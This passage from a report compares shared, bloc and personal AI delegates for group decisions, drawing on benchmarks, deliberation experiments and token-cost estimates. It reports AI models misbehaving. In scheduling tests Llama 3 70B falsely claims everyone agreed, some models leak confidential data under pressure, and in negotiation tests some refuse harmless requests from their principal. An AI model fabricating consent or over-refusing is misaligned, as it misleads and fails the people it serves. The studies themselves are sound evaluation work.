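
d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d−1)

models, where μ sets the size of the grid's steps and α its minimum. With μ at 0.1 and α at 0.01, the permitted loss is 20 percent plus a fixed allowance, and the limit is about 560 models for two goals, 232,000 for three and 86 million for four. The number of dimensions is again the main obstacle, at least in theory.

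In practice, a handful of models was enough. One experiment used four qualities, including coherence and safety, out of the 19 that a separate scoring model measures. The largest grid had 14,911 weightings, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five. The table shows the largest loss on any of 50 test weightings, relative to a model trained for that weighting.

| Models kept | PALM | Evenly spaced weights | Random weights |
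|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 43.4% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

PALM had an advantage because it trained about a dozen models and chose among them, while the other methods trained only as many as they kept. When Kim and colleagues tested the same portfolios on all 19 qualities, the gaps were only moderately larger, probably because many of the qualities are correlated.

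Evenly spaced weights can produce a redundant model. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues asked models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. A model with equal weights on two goals gave almost the same answer as one that considered only the second goal. A model with the weights PALM chose, about 0.7 and 0.3, gave a clearly different answer.

### Matching the spread of opinion

PALM covers every set of priorities, regardless of how many people in the group hold it, or whether anyone does. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) start from people's choices instead. They train several reward models, which score responses during training, and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it.

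Three reward models, one with each bloc's ranking, would match the tenants perfectly if weighted 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. For example, 55 percent of the weight would favour A over D. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard in general, but Halpern and colleagues proved that an approximate one can be small. For an average squared error of ε, the number of models needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, however many people took part.

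They tested a practical method on four datasets, training each new reward model to correct the errors that remained. Two to four models matched the spread of people's choices better than any single model could, even one that always sided with the majority. The improvement levelled off at about six models. These results measure how well the reward models predict disagreement. The researchers didn't use the reward models to train delegates.

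Matching the shares doesn't reveal who the blocs are. Suppose 40 tenants ranked the packages A-D-B-C, 30 ranked them B-D-A-C, 15 ranked them D-B-A-C and 15 ranked them C-A-D-B. Every pairwise vote would come out exactly as it does with the real tenants, but D would be 15 people's favourite, and the lift's supporters would put repairs second instead of last. An association with only anonymous comparisons can't tell these tenants from the real ones, so it could give its bloc delegates the wrong second choices to negotiate for.

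Halpern and colleagues also suggest removing outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with people far more often than necessary. They want to exclude extreme views that most people would strongly reject, but the test can't distinguish these from the views of an ordinary minority. Across all six pairs of packages, the lift tenants' ranking disagrees with a randomly chosen tenant 66 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for the repair tenants' ranking, which is the lowest rate possible. If the association removed every model that disagreed more than twice as often as the best one, it would remove the lift tenants' model.

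### How members end up in blocs

The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes the typical approach to training several reward models, which is to group people by demographics or apparent preferences and train one model for each group. Both methods can put people in the wrong group.

Demographic groups are easy to form, but Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. If the association had one delegate for older tenants and one for younger ones, a 30-year-old who wants a lift for her mother would probably get a delegate that argues for something else. Dividing people more finely may leave too little data about each group to train a model.

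The result of clustering people by preferences depends on the number of clusters. A common method, k-means, groups people so that their scores are as close as possible to their cluster's average. If the association asks for two clusters of tenants, k-means puts the lift tenants with the rent tenants. Package B has the highest average score in that cluster, so the cluster's delegate argues for lower rent, which the lift tenants score at 2.

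That is a mistake if the landlord offers a lift or the mixed package, because the lift tenants then need a delegate of their own. If each flat can choose only between repairs and lower rent, the lift tenants prefer lower rent anyway, and two delegates are enough. It is therefore better to form blocs after the options are known than to reuse old ones.

Two experiments suggest that checking each result works better than clustering alone. Boehmer and colleagues compared their slates with statements written for ready-made clusters, using 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Their method also used clusters to find possible groups, but then predicted which people would support each statement. A language model rated how well the assigned statements represented people on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 3.54 for their method and 2.79 for clustering. The advantage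 was smaller on three sets of drug reviews, and neither the residents nor the reviewers were asked how well the statements represented them. When Kim and colleagues used k-means clustering instead of pruning to choose three models for a task with three goals, the largest loss rose from 3.5 to 23 percent.

Tenants could instead read the delegates' briefs and choose a delegate themselves. That takes time, but it lets a tenant who was put in the wrong cluster switch, and choosing a delegate is clearer evidence of consent than being assigned to a cluster. The association would still need a default for tenants who don't choose.

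Another option is to adjust one shared model slightly for each person. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate someone's position on a few common dimensions from a few answers. This avoids fixed blocs, but they warn that such personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

### One decision still needs a rule

Bloc delegates work best when each bloc can have its own outcome. If the landlord will carry out only one package, the delegates still need a rule for combining their preferences, and the group has to decide how much each delegate's vote counts.

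If every delegate had one vote, the 15 lift tenants would have as much power as the 55 repair tenants, or almost four times as much per person. Blocs could also gain power by splitting. With one delegate per bloc, D wins, but if the rent tenants registered as three blocs of ten, they would have three of the five votes and could choose B. The repair tenants could respond by splitting into even more blocs.

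Weighting each delegate by the number of members it represents removes this incentive, but it lets the repair delegate impose A. Small blocs then need the same protections as under a shared delegate, such as reserved rights or a share of repeated decisions in proportion to their size.

Giving each delegate one vote is fair in a narrow sense when blocs are equal in size, like those of Fish and colleagues, but grouping tenants this way can still change the result. A direct vote would choose A, but with the five delegates in the earlier table, D beats A by three votes to two, because 15 repair tenants have delegates whose brief is D. The lift tenants would welcome that result, but it comes from how the method rounded the blocs, not from the tenants' votes. The association can prevent this by using the bloc delegates only to negotiate and counting each tenant's own vote on the final package.

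## Tests of shared and personal delegates

A shared delegate has to keep track of who asked for what, and any delegate has to defend the preferences it represents against people who want something else. Researchers have tested language models on these abilities separately, but few experiments compare shared and personal delegates directly.

### Can one model serve several people?

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of tests in which one model serves several simulated office workers. They tested 26 models in three kinds of scenario. In the first, users give conflicting instructions, as when a chief executive tells the model to halt a project and an engineer asks it to continue. In the second, the model must withhold confidential information, such as salaries, from users who pretend to have permission or say the matter is urgent. In the third, it must schedule a meeting at a time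 that suits every required attendee.

| Scenario | What the model must do | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Choose which requests to accept | 97.3 |
| Conflicting instructions | Carry out the accepted requests | 93.4 |
| Access control | Keep information from unauthorised users | 100.0 |
| Access control | Give it to authorised users | 97.5 |
| Scheduling | Find a valid meeting time | 80.1 |

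These scores belong to four different models. The best average across all five measures was 90.5, by GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Even the strongest models became less accurate when instructions conflicted. GLM-5.3's score for carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 when they were compatible to 91.2 when they conflicted, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2 to 86.8, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 92.4 to 82.0. Job titles could also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues gave junior employees authority over their seniors and told four models to follow that authority rather than job titles. Three did so without difficulty, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. A tenants' delegate with the same flaw might defer to whoever sounds most important.

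Privacy tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 for privacy in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9, but it gave authorised users what they asked for only about 60 percent of the time. A shared delegate that has interviewed all 100 tenants could fail either way, by telling the repair bloc what the lift bloc would settle for or by refusing to show a tenant her own profile.

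Scheduling was the hardest task. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2 percent of cases when users gave their availability at the start, but in only 75.0 percent when it had to ask for some of it. As groups grew from two to 20 people, success rates fell and conversations took longer. In one case, an employee called Rupert said he could meet only at 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. Llama 3 70B, an older model, announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30 and listed Rupert as attending.

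Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on four models with only one person speaking, to find out whether the number of speakers caused these failures. In the scheduling test, a single organiser answered from everyone's calendars, with the same participants and constraints. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, so keeping track of several people was harder for the models than finding a suitable time.

All four models served authorised users better when nobody else took part, but three of them leaked more when they were alone with an attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in group conversations but revealed something secret in 32 percent of the one-to-one conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with three times as much privacy loss in group conversations as in one-to-one conversations. Giving each tenant a separate agent therefore wouldn't guarantee confidentiality.

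Muses-Bench measures how well a model follows priorities it is given. Yang and colleagues fixed each user's authority, permissions or weight in advance and left the general problem of combining preferences to future work. A model with a perfect score could therefore still choose either A or D for the tenants. The exact scores also depend on which model plays the users, and scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them.

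### Loyalty against the other side

A personal delegate has one principal but must still deal with people whose interests differ from that principal's, as a shared delegate does when it negotiates with a landlord. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi tested whether 13 models stay loyal to their principal in such dealings. In a typical case, an agent is selling a car for $15,000 and knows that its principal would accept $12,000. The buyer, played by another model, asks for the lowest price or threatens to walk away. The agent fails if it reveals the limit or makes a concession its principal hasn't allowed. It also fails if it is so guarded that it refuses harmless requests from its principal, such as summarising her notes.

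Nine models failed in fewer than 20 percent of cases, one in 46 percent, and three, including GPT-5, in 54 to 75 percent, mostly by refusing too much. Li and Shi then told the models to treat the other side as a stranger they couldn't verify and to keep the principal's limits private. These instructions helped some of the better models but not the worst three, and could also make an agent mistake its own principal for the stranger. In a separate test, this happened in nine of 12 cases, but in only three once the researchers labelled each message to show whom the agent was talking to. Neither instructions nor further training produced a model that rarely leaked and rarely refused.

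The opponents in these tests were AI models, and people may be better at extracting secrets. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of opponents. A shared delegate bargains only with the landlord, but 100 personal delegates bargaining with one another form 4,950 pairs, and in each pair either agent could reveal what its tenant would settle for.

### The closest direct comparison

The closest to a direct test is a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 746 US adults to divide imaginary budgets among four priorities within an AI policy topic. For privacy, the priorities were getting people's consent before using their data, limiting government surveillance, using less personal data, and giving people control of their data and payment for it. Everyone tried three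 processes in random order, each on a randomly chosen topic, and rated them from 1 to 10 at the end.

| Process | What the participant did | How the group reached a budget | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI | Answered an interview | One model wrote it from this interview and four with simulated people | 6.1 |
| Personal delegates | Answered an interview | The participant's agent discussed it with four others, and a writer model drafted it | 6.9 |
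| Taking part directly | Joined the discussion | The participant discussed it with four agents playing simulated people, and a writer model drafted it | 7.6 |

The single AI acted much like a shared delegate for five people. Participants preferred personal delegates to it and preferred taking part to both.

The delegates closed more of the gap between the single AI and taking part directly on some measures than on others. Anthis and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations, which compare a difference with the usual spread of people's ratings.

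| Measure | Gain over the single AI with delegates | Gain over the single AI from taking part | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Direct rating of all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The researchers emphasise the satisfaction questionnaire, in which delegates closed 68 percent of the gap. But when people rated the three processes against each other, delegates closed only 58 percent, or 53 percent if calculated from the average scores of 6.1, 6.9 and 7.6. That rating is closest to the choice a group would face, so it is safer to say that delegates closed about half the gap in satisfaction. They did better on fairness, where the remaining difference between using a delegate and taking part wasn't statistically significant.

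More accurate delegates might not close the rest of the gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and differences in these judgements explained almost none of the gap. Some missed being involved. One wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents argued more assertively were more favourable to delegation. Taking part changed people's own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 13.9 with a delegate, which fits the idea that people refine their views by arguing.

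The study has serious limits as a guide for real groups. Each participant's four companions were simulated, so nobody lost an argument to a real neighbour, and the single AI never had to serve five real people. Participants also hadn't tried a discussion among real people, and those asked to compare one with delegates split evenly.

The study also measured how people felt about the processes, not whether delegates got them better results. People can overlook large differences in results. In Anthropic's office marketplace, those with a weaker model got worse prices but considered their deals just as fair. The budgets in this study were imaginary, so participants had even less reason to examine the outcome. They could also follow a discussion among several agents in only one of the processes, and might have rated delegates higher for that reason alone.

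### One agent each, but unequal influence

Before recruiting people, Anthis and colleagues ran simulations with agents that represented simulated people. The agents first wrote rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and in all 1,000 deliberations they agreed at the earliest opportunity. Ninety percent of the simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's set, but 69 percent also found it in another group's set. Most groups had written similar rules, and 916 of the 1,000 sets required human approval for some actions. As with the tenants' vague brief, agreement on a text was easy because nobody had to give anything up. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

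They then ran 5,947 deliberations with five agents each and randomly varied the instructions that the simulated people gave their agents. They measured a person's influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ · Σₖ |pₖ − gₖ|

Here pₖ is the percentage the person wanted to spend on priority *k*, and gₖ is the percentage the group chose. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group splits it equally, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

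People had more influence if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated the preferred budget in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those on Mistral Large had the least. Relying on logical arguments rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 deliberations among agents from Google's Gemini family and found the same pattern. The table shows the size of each effect in that version. The first two are calculated from the average effect per word and per step on the scale.

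| Difference between two agents | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Cooperativeness of 1 instead of 10 (out of 10) | 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

These gains are more significant than they look beside an average similarity of 75 percent, because having an agent in the discussion added only about 6 points. A simulated person's budget was already 69 percent similar to those of groups it hadn't joined. If the effects add up, an agent with the first four advantages would end up nearly 11 points closer to its principal's wishes than an agent with none of them.

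This suggests that giving each person an agent may not give everyone an equal say. Two tenants with equally accurate profiles could get different results because one of them told her agent to write at length and concede nothing, or paid for a better model. If all 100 tenants did the same, nobody would gain an advantage, but the discussion would be longer and less cooperative. Among the human participants, 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation by other users.

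In the main experiment, agents that overstated their principals' preferred numbers did worse than agents that stated them accurately. In the Gemini version, they did no better. These results are reassuring for this kind of discussion, but more sophisticated misreporting might still help an agent.

An association could reduce the inequality by giving every tenant the same model, limiting message length and rotating the speaking order. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets, which let each agent choose when to use a fixed number of turns, but they haven't tested them. A final vote would also help, because each agent gets one vote however much it says. Shared delegates may have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues warn that models can favour assertive wording when users disagree, so a tenant who gave a long, forceful interview might count for more than one who gave a short one.

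### Personal delegates in a bargaining game

The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides stronger evidence about outcomes because its 243 participants, in groups of three, were all real people whose bonuses depended on what they earned. Groups without AI achieved about 54 percent of the greatest possible combined gain, and access to a delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points.

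That finding is tentative. If delegates had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Correcting for the fact that three kinds of AI help were tested raises this to 10 percent, above the usual limit of 5. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment. The AI took about 11 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players with an advisor or coach less time to consider its suggestions, while a delegate could act immediately. Some of the delegate's advantage may therefore come from the time limit.

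Delegates didn't seem to exploit players who bargained for themselves. In games with delegates, people who never used one to make an offer gained 22 percent more than players in groups without AI, and slightly more than those who did use one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' generous offers created better trades for everyone, but caution that skilled bargainers may have been more likely to make their own offers. Non-users in the advisor games did no better than players in groups without AI, even though the advisor's proposals were about as good as the delegates'. This supports the explanation that non-users were more skilled.

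The experiment had no shared delegate, but it gives an upper limit for one. The researchers calculated the greatest possible total gain with a program that knew how much each player valued every colour. A shared delegate could in principle reach that maximum, but only if all three players gave it honest and complete profiles, and they would often gain by lying. In simulations, three AI agents that each represented one player and kept that player's values private reached about 60 percent of the maximum. The greatest total could also leave one player with very little.

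### Proxy agents and direct summaries

A shared delegate can also use personal agents to help write its brief. *TeamFusion* (Liu, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a direct summary. The system creates a proxy agent from each member's comments, has the agents take turns discussing the question, and gives the discussion to another agent, which writes the final document.

The test used 500 simulated teams of four, assembled from Americans' written comments on technology and public policy. Each document received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it represented the comments. The scoring followed the method of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, whose trained judge agreed only moderately with people. The table gives the results for open-ended questions.

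| Model | Direct summary | Best general method with similar computation | Proxy agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.586 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.599 | 0.621 |

Proxy agents did best with every model, but extra computation explains part of their lead. For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues tested two general methods that used a similar amount of computation: having a model repeatedly revise its own summary, and having several agents debate without representing anyone. The better of the two achieved about a tenth of the proxy agents' improvement with Llama, half with GPT-4.1 and four fifths with GPT-4.1 mini. A shared delegate might therefore get much of the benefit by checking its own draft several times. The proxy agents kept their lead in teams of up to ten, the largest size tested.

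Liu and colleagues also worked with nine professional designers, who ranked six advertisements for each of 50 briefs and explained their choices. After the designers' proxy agents had discussed these views, the system produced three new advertisements, and the designers ranked them alongside the team's three previous favourites. A new one came first in 42 percent of cases for full teams and 50 percent for pairs. Half of the ranked advertisements were new, so a random order would also have put a new one first half the time. This suggests that the new designs were about as popular as the old favourites. On average, the designers gave their agents' comments 4.06 out of 5 for how well they matched their own reasoning.

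In a live pilot, two teams of three took 12.4 minutes to reach a decision with the system and 18.0 minutes without it. Five of the six people preferred using it. The pilot was too small to support firm conclusions, and neither it nor the test with designers included a setup in which one AI summarised everyone's views.

Adobe Research's project summary, *TeamFusion* (2026), acknowledges that the system may struggle with zero-sum conflicts, in which one side's gain is another's loss. An advertisement can combine one designer's colours with another's layout, but the landlord must either build a lift or not.

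### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment described here tests both shared and personal delegates, with equal resources, on binding decisions for real groups. Anthis and colleagues compared the two, but each group included only one real person and the money was imaginary. The bargaining game had real players who earned real money, but no shared delegate. Liu and colleagues matched the amount of computation, but their simulated teams had no decisions to make.

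Field studies don't fill the gap either. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) describes a shared agent that real workplace teams used in chats, documents and meetings, but it was mainly meant to help them coordinate, not to decide for members who disagreed. Real people also use Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues studied, but its group statements aren't binding.

To run the missing experiment, researchers could recruit tenants' associations or clubs and give each one money for a single shared improvement. Members would first score the options privately. The researchers would promise not to show these scores to any delegate, so members would have no reason to distort them. The researchers would then randomly assign each group either a shared delegate or personal delegates, and the group would have to spend the money as the delegates decided. Some groups could instead vote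 without AI, to test whether delegates help at all.

Both arrangements would need the same model, total computation, amount of each member's time and aggregation rule. If the shared delegate maximised the sum of scores while the personal delegates used the Borda count, the difference in rules would lead the shared delegate to choose A and the personal delegates to choose D, even if both represented the tenants perfectly.

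The researchers could then use the private scores to calculate how well each bloc did, and ask members some months later whether they would use the same arrangement again. Because everyone in a group shares one outcome, the number of groups matters more than the number of people. The experiment would need about 64 groups per arrangement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two arrangements. With ten members per group, that is 1,280 people, compared with the 746 whom Anthis and colleagues could recruit individually.

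## What each arrangement costs

A group can calculate much of the difference in cost between shared and personal delegates. AI companies publish their prices, and with a few assumptions the group can work out how much text a model has to read under each arrangement. Nobody has yet measured how well the two arrangements represent the same real group.

### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Shared delegate | Bloc delegates | Personal delegates |
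|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what members want | One interview per member | One interview per member | One interview per member |
| Combining their preferences | Grows in proportion to the group | Grows in proportion to the group, plus talks between blocs | Grows in proportion to the group for a vote, but with its square for a debate |
| Acting | One negotiation | One, or one per bloc | One, or one per member |
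| Checking and correcting | Everyone checks the same brief | Everyone checks their bloc's brief | Everyone checks their own profile |
| Losses from poor representation | One mistake can affect the whole group | One mistake can affect a bloc | One mistake usually affects one member |

The interviews cost the same under every arrangement. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives a price of 5 cents a minute for spoken conversation with its GPT-Live model, so 100 ten-minute interviews would cost $50. The costs start to differ when the delegates read the results.

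### Counting the tokens

Suppose each of *n* = 100 tenants has a profile of *p* = 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. A shared delegate that reads every profile once takes in

n · p = 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tokens

If each tenant has a personal delegate that reads its own profile and a description of the options, *q* = 500 tokens long, and then votes, the total is

n · (p + q) = 100 × 1,500 = 150,000 tokens

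Now suppose the personal delegates debate for *T* = 5 rounds instead. In each round, every delegate writes a message of *m* = 200 tokens, after rereading its profile and all the messages from earlier rounds. There is nothing to reread in the first round, but there are 20,000 tokens of messages in the second and 80,000 in the fifth. The total is

n · T · p + n² · m · T(T − 1)/2 = 500,000 + 20,000,000 = 20.5 million tokens

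Rereading the options each time would add only about 1 percent.

With *k* = 3 bloc delegates, a model first reads all the profiles and writes a 1,000-token brief for each bloc. The three delegates then debate under the same rules:

n · p + k · T · p + k² · m · T(T − 1)/2 = 100,000 + 15,000 + 18,000 = 133,000 tokens

Replacing one agent with 100 that vote increases the reading by half. Letting the 100 debate multiplies it by a further 137, so communication adds far more reading than the number of agents does. The gap also widens as the group grows. With 200 tenants, the shared delegate would read 200,000 tokens and the voting delegates 300,000, but the debating delegates would read 81 million, almost four times as many as with 100 tenants.

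A shared delegate is limited instead by its context window, which must hold all the profiles for the delegate to read them together. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* offers windows of up to 1 million tokens, enough for just under 1,000 profiles of this length.

### Cheaper ways to debate

Most of the 20.5 million tokens are repeats, because every delegate rereads the same messages in each round. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) derives the same pattern, in which token use grows with the square of both the number of agents and the number of rounds. It compresses the history into images, which cuts token use by more than 90 percent.

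A group can also limit what each agent reads. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives separate cost formulas for agents that reread the whole history and agents that read only the previous round. The cost grows with the square of the number of rounds in the first case, but only in proportion to the number of rounds in the second. *SVR-MAD* (2026) compares its method with two others that limit communication. One lets agents exchange everything within small random groups but only final answers between groups, and the other cuts the links between agents whose answers are similar.

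Here is what such changes would do to the tenants' debate:

| What each delegate reads | Input tokens | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier message | 20.5 million | Nothing |
| Only messages from other blocs | About 12 million | Differences within its own bloc |
| Only the previous round | 8.5 million | Arguments that nobody repeated |
| Messages at its own table of ten, after which ten spokespersons debate | 2.75 million | Views that are thinly spread across tables |
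| A 500-token summary of the previous round | 0.78 million | Whatever the summary omits |

The two cheapest methods can drop a small bloc's views, so a group that uses them should check that each bloc's main request is still included in the last round.

### Prices in late 2026

The leading companies charge similar prices. In late November 2026, their own pages listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, and the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for all four.

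| Arrangement | Input at $2 per million | Input at $8 per million |
|---|---|---|
| One shared delegate | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Three bloc delegates that debate | $0.27 | $1.06 |
| 100 personal delegates that vote | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| 100 personal delegates that debate | $41 | $164 |

For a single decision, personal delegates that vote cost a tenants' association only 40 cents more than a shared delegate, even with the strongest models. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people were more satisfied with personal delegates than with a single AI, and that added satisfaction may well be worth the extra cost.

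Caching makes the debate much cheaper. When several prompts begin with identical text, the provider can store the processed opening and charge less for reusing it. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Each reuse restarts the five minutes at no extra charge. Reading stored text costs a fortieth of the normal price on Fable 5.2 and a twentieth on Sonnet 5.5.

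The cost depends heavily on the order of the text in each prompt. If every prompt starts with the shared messages and ends with the tenant's own profile, each new round of messages needs to be stored only once, and the debate's input costs about $9 on Fable 5.2 instead of $164. If the profile comes first, no two delegates' prompts begin alike, so the messages have to be stored separately for each delegate and the input costs about $80. The software also has to wait for one delegate to start replying before it sends the other 99 prompts, because the stored text isn't available until then.

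Actual savings are likely to be smaller. *ACEM* (2026), a model for estimating the cost of AI software engineering, cites an evaluation in which caching cut the cost of agents' work by 41 to 80 percent. The tenants' debate is unusually well suited to caching because nearly all of its text is shared.

Caching lowers the cost of reading, so writing makes up a larger share of the total. The debate's 500 messages contain 100,000 tokens, which cost $4 on Fable 5.2. If each delegate also produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each message, billed as output, that would add $20. Voting delegates write very little, and they can use Anthropic's half-price batch service because no ballot depends on another. Debating delegates would have to wait for a new batch in every round.

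A shared delegate usually costs less than several bloc delegates, but price rules can reverse that order. Anthropic's cheapest current model, Haiku 5.5, costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones. A shared delegate that reads 100 profiles plus the options just exceeds the limit and costs 5 cents. Three bloc delegates each stay under it and together cost little more than 1 cent.

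### Measured costs of debate

Experiments confirm that the number of tokens read in a debate grows faster than the number of agents. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave exam questions and mathematics problems to teams of up to 30 copies of a small language model. Each agent answered once and then revised its answer twice, before each revision reading either the other agents' answers (debate) or only its own (self-correction). Their figures imply that 30 debating agents read about 9 to 13 times as many tokens as 30 self-correcting ones. Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between the two conditions on each test.

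Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how many different answers a team effectively gave. They defined this effective team size as 2^H, where H is the variety of the answers in bits. It equals 1 if everyone agrees and 30 if 30 agents all give different answers. On the hardest multiple-choice exam questions in one collection, 30 debating agents had an effective size of only 1.12. Debate used 91,000 input tokens per effective agent, compared with 7,500 for self-correction.

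That looks wasteful if the aim is to find a correct answer, but in a vote the number of delegates on each side matters. The tenants' 55, 30 and 15 votes have an effective size of about 2.65 by the same formula. Keeping three delegates and removing the other 97 as duplicates would remove the evidence that more than half of the tenants want repairs. The tenants can safely save the expense of having 55 delegates read one another's identical arguments.

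The gap is smaller for smaller teams. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, and almost all of the increase came from reading other agents' messages. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to compare debate with a vote among nine independent answers. The debating models read about ten times as much text and used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens overall, but their accuracy was the same or lower. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agents did at least as well on questions that required several steps.

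Using more agents doesn't always cost more, so the number of agents alone is not a reliable basis for estimating cost. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs on industrial maintenance tasks used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs. However, the two kinds of run involved different tasks, and one type of single-agent task raised the single-agent average considerably.

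### A structured debate at 62 times the cost

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, tested a much more elaborate procedure. One agent defined the problem, a second generated ideas, a third challenged them and a fourth combined them. The agents first wrote down their views independently, then labelled each contribution as a proposal, a challenge or one of 12 other types. If they couldn't agree, a fixed sequence of rules determined the winner. Each session was supposed to end with a decision, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question.

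Another language model scored the results of 45 tasks out of 10, without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Tokens per task | Overall quality | Quality when information was scattered | Quality on routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3,809 | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 |
| Four agents in free debate | 9,458 | 7.75 | 9.03 | 8.58 |
| Four separate answers and a judge | 31,987 | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 |
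| Structured deliberation | 237,565 | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 |

Structured deliberation used 62 times as many tokens as one agent and did worse overall. It did better only when the answer depended on combining information from different perspectives. That advantage was statistically significant but based on only five tasks. The free debate used fewer tokens than the four separate answers, so with only four agents, answer length can affect token use more than communication does.

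Prakash expected a session to use about 80,000 tokens, but the real figure was three times higher because the prompts had many stages and the agents kept accumulating text. Estimates like those for the tenants can be too low by a similar factor once the software adds its own instructions and notes.

The procedure produced a minority report in 98 percent of cases, whereas the other systems never did. But a group can get one without a 238,000-token deliberation by instructing its shared delegate to write a few hundred words on what each losing bloc wanted.

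Most of these experiments test reasoning, whereas delegates also have to represent people who want different things. The measurements are good evidence of what debate costs, but they provide little evidence of whether it would represent the tenants better.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that communication between agents can't add information about the answer if their separate evidence contains nothing relevant beyond what they all share. Personal delegates start with different evidence, because each has read only one profile, so they can learn from one another. But a shared delegate that has read all 100 profiles already has all of that evidence, at a small fraction of the cost.

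Even when agents have different evidence, they may not use it well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence between debating agents and found that they did better than a vote with a smaller budget, but worse than agents that received irrelevant messages and worse than random guessing among the four options. This makes it harder to rely on the advantage that Prakash found for scattered information.

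### One negotiation or a hundred

After the members' preferences have been combined, somebody has to deal with the landlord. Suppose the landlord's agent opens the talks and the tenants' delegate replies *R* = 10 times. Before each reply, the delegate rereads a brief of *b* = 1,000 tokens and the whole conversation so far, in which every message has *m* = 200 tokens. The delegate reads

R · b + R² · m = 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000 tokens

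One negotiation by a shared delegate costs 24 cents on Fable 5.2. Three bloc negotiations would cost 72 cents, and a hundred separate ones $24. Personal delegates would also need only one negotiation for a package that covers the whole building, because they could vote first and send one negotiator. A hundred negotiations make sense only if the flats can get different terms, in which case 24 cents per tenant is a small price for a deal that fits each tenant better.

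A shared delegate can lose much of its advantage if it rereads all 100 profiles before every reply instead of a short brief. One negotiation then uses about 1 million tokens, a third as many as 100 separate negotiations. Caching the profiles may not help, because the cache usually expires after five minutes and a landlord may take days to reply.

The most expensive design would have the tenants' delegates bargain with one another in pairs. With 4,950 pairs and conversations of the same length, they would read about 287 million tokens, which would cost roughly $2,300 on Fable 5.2.

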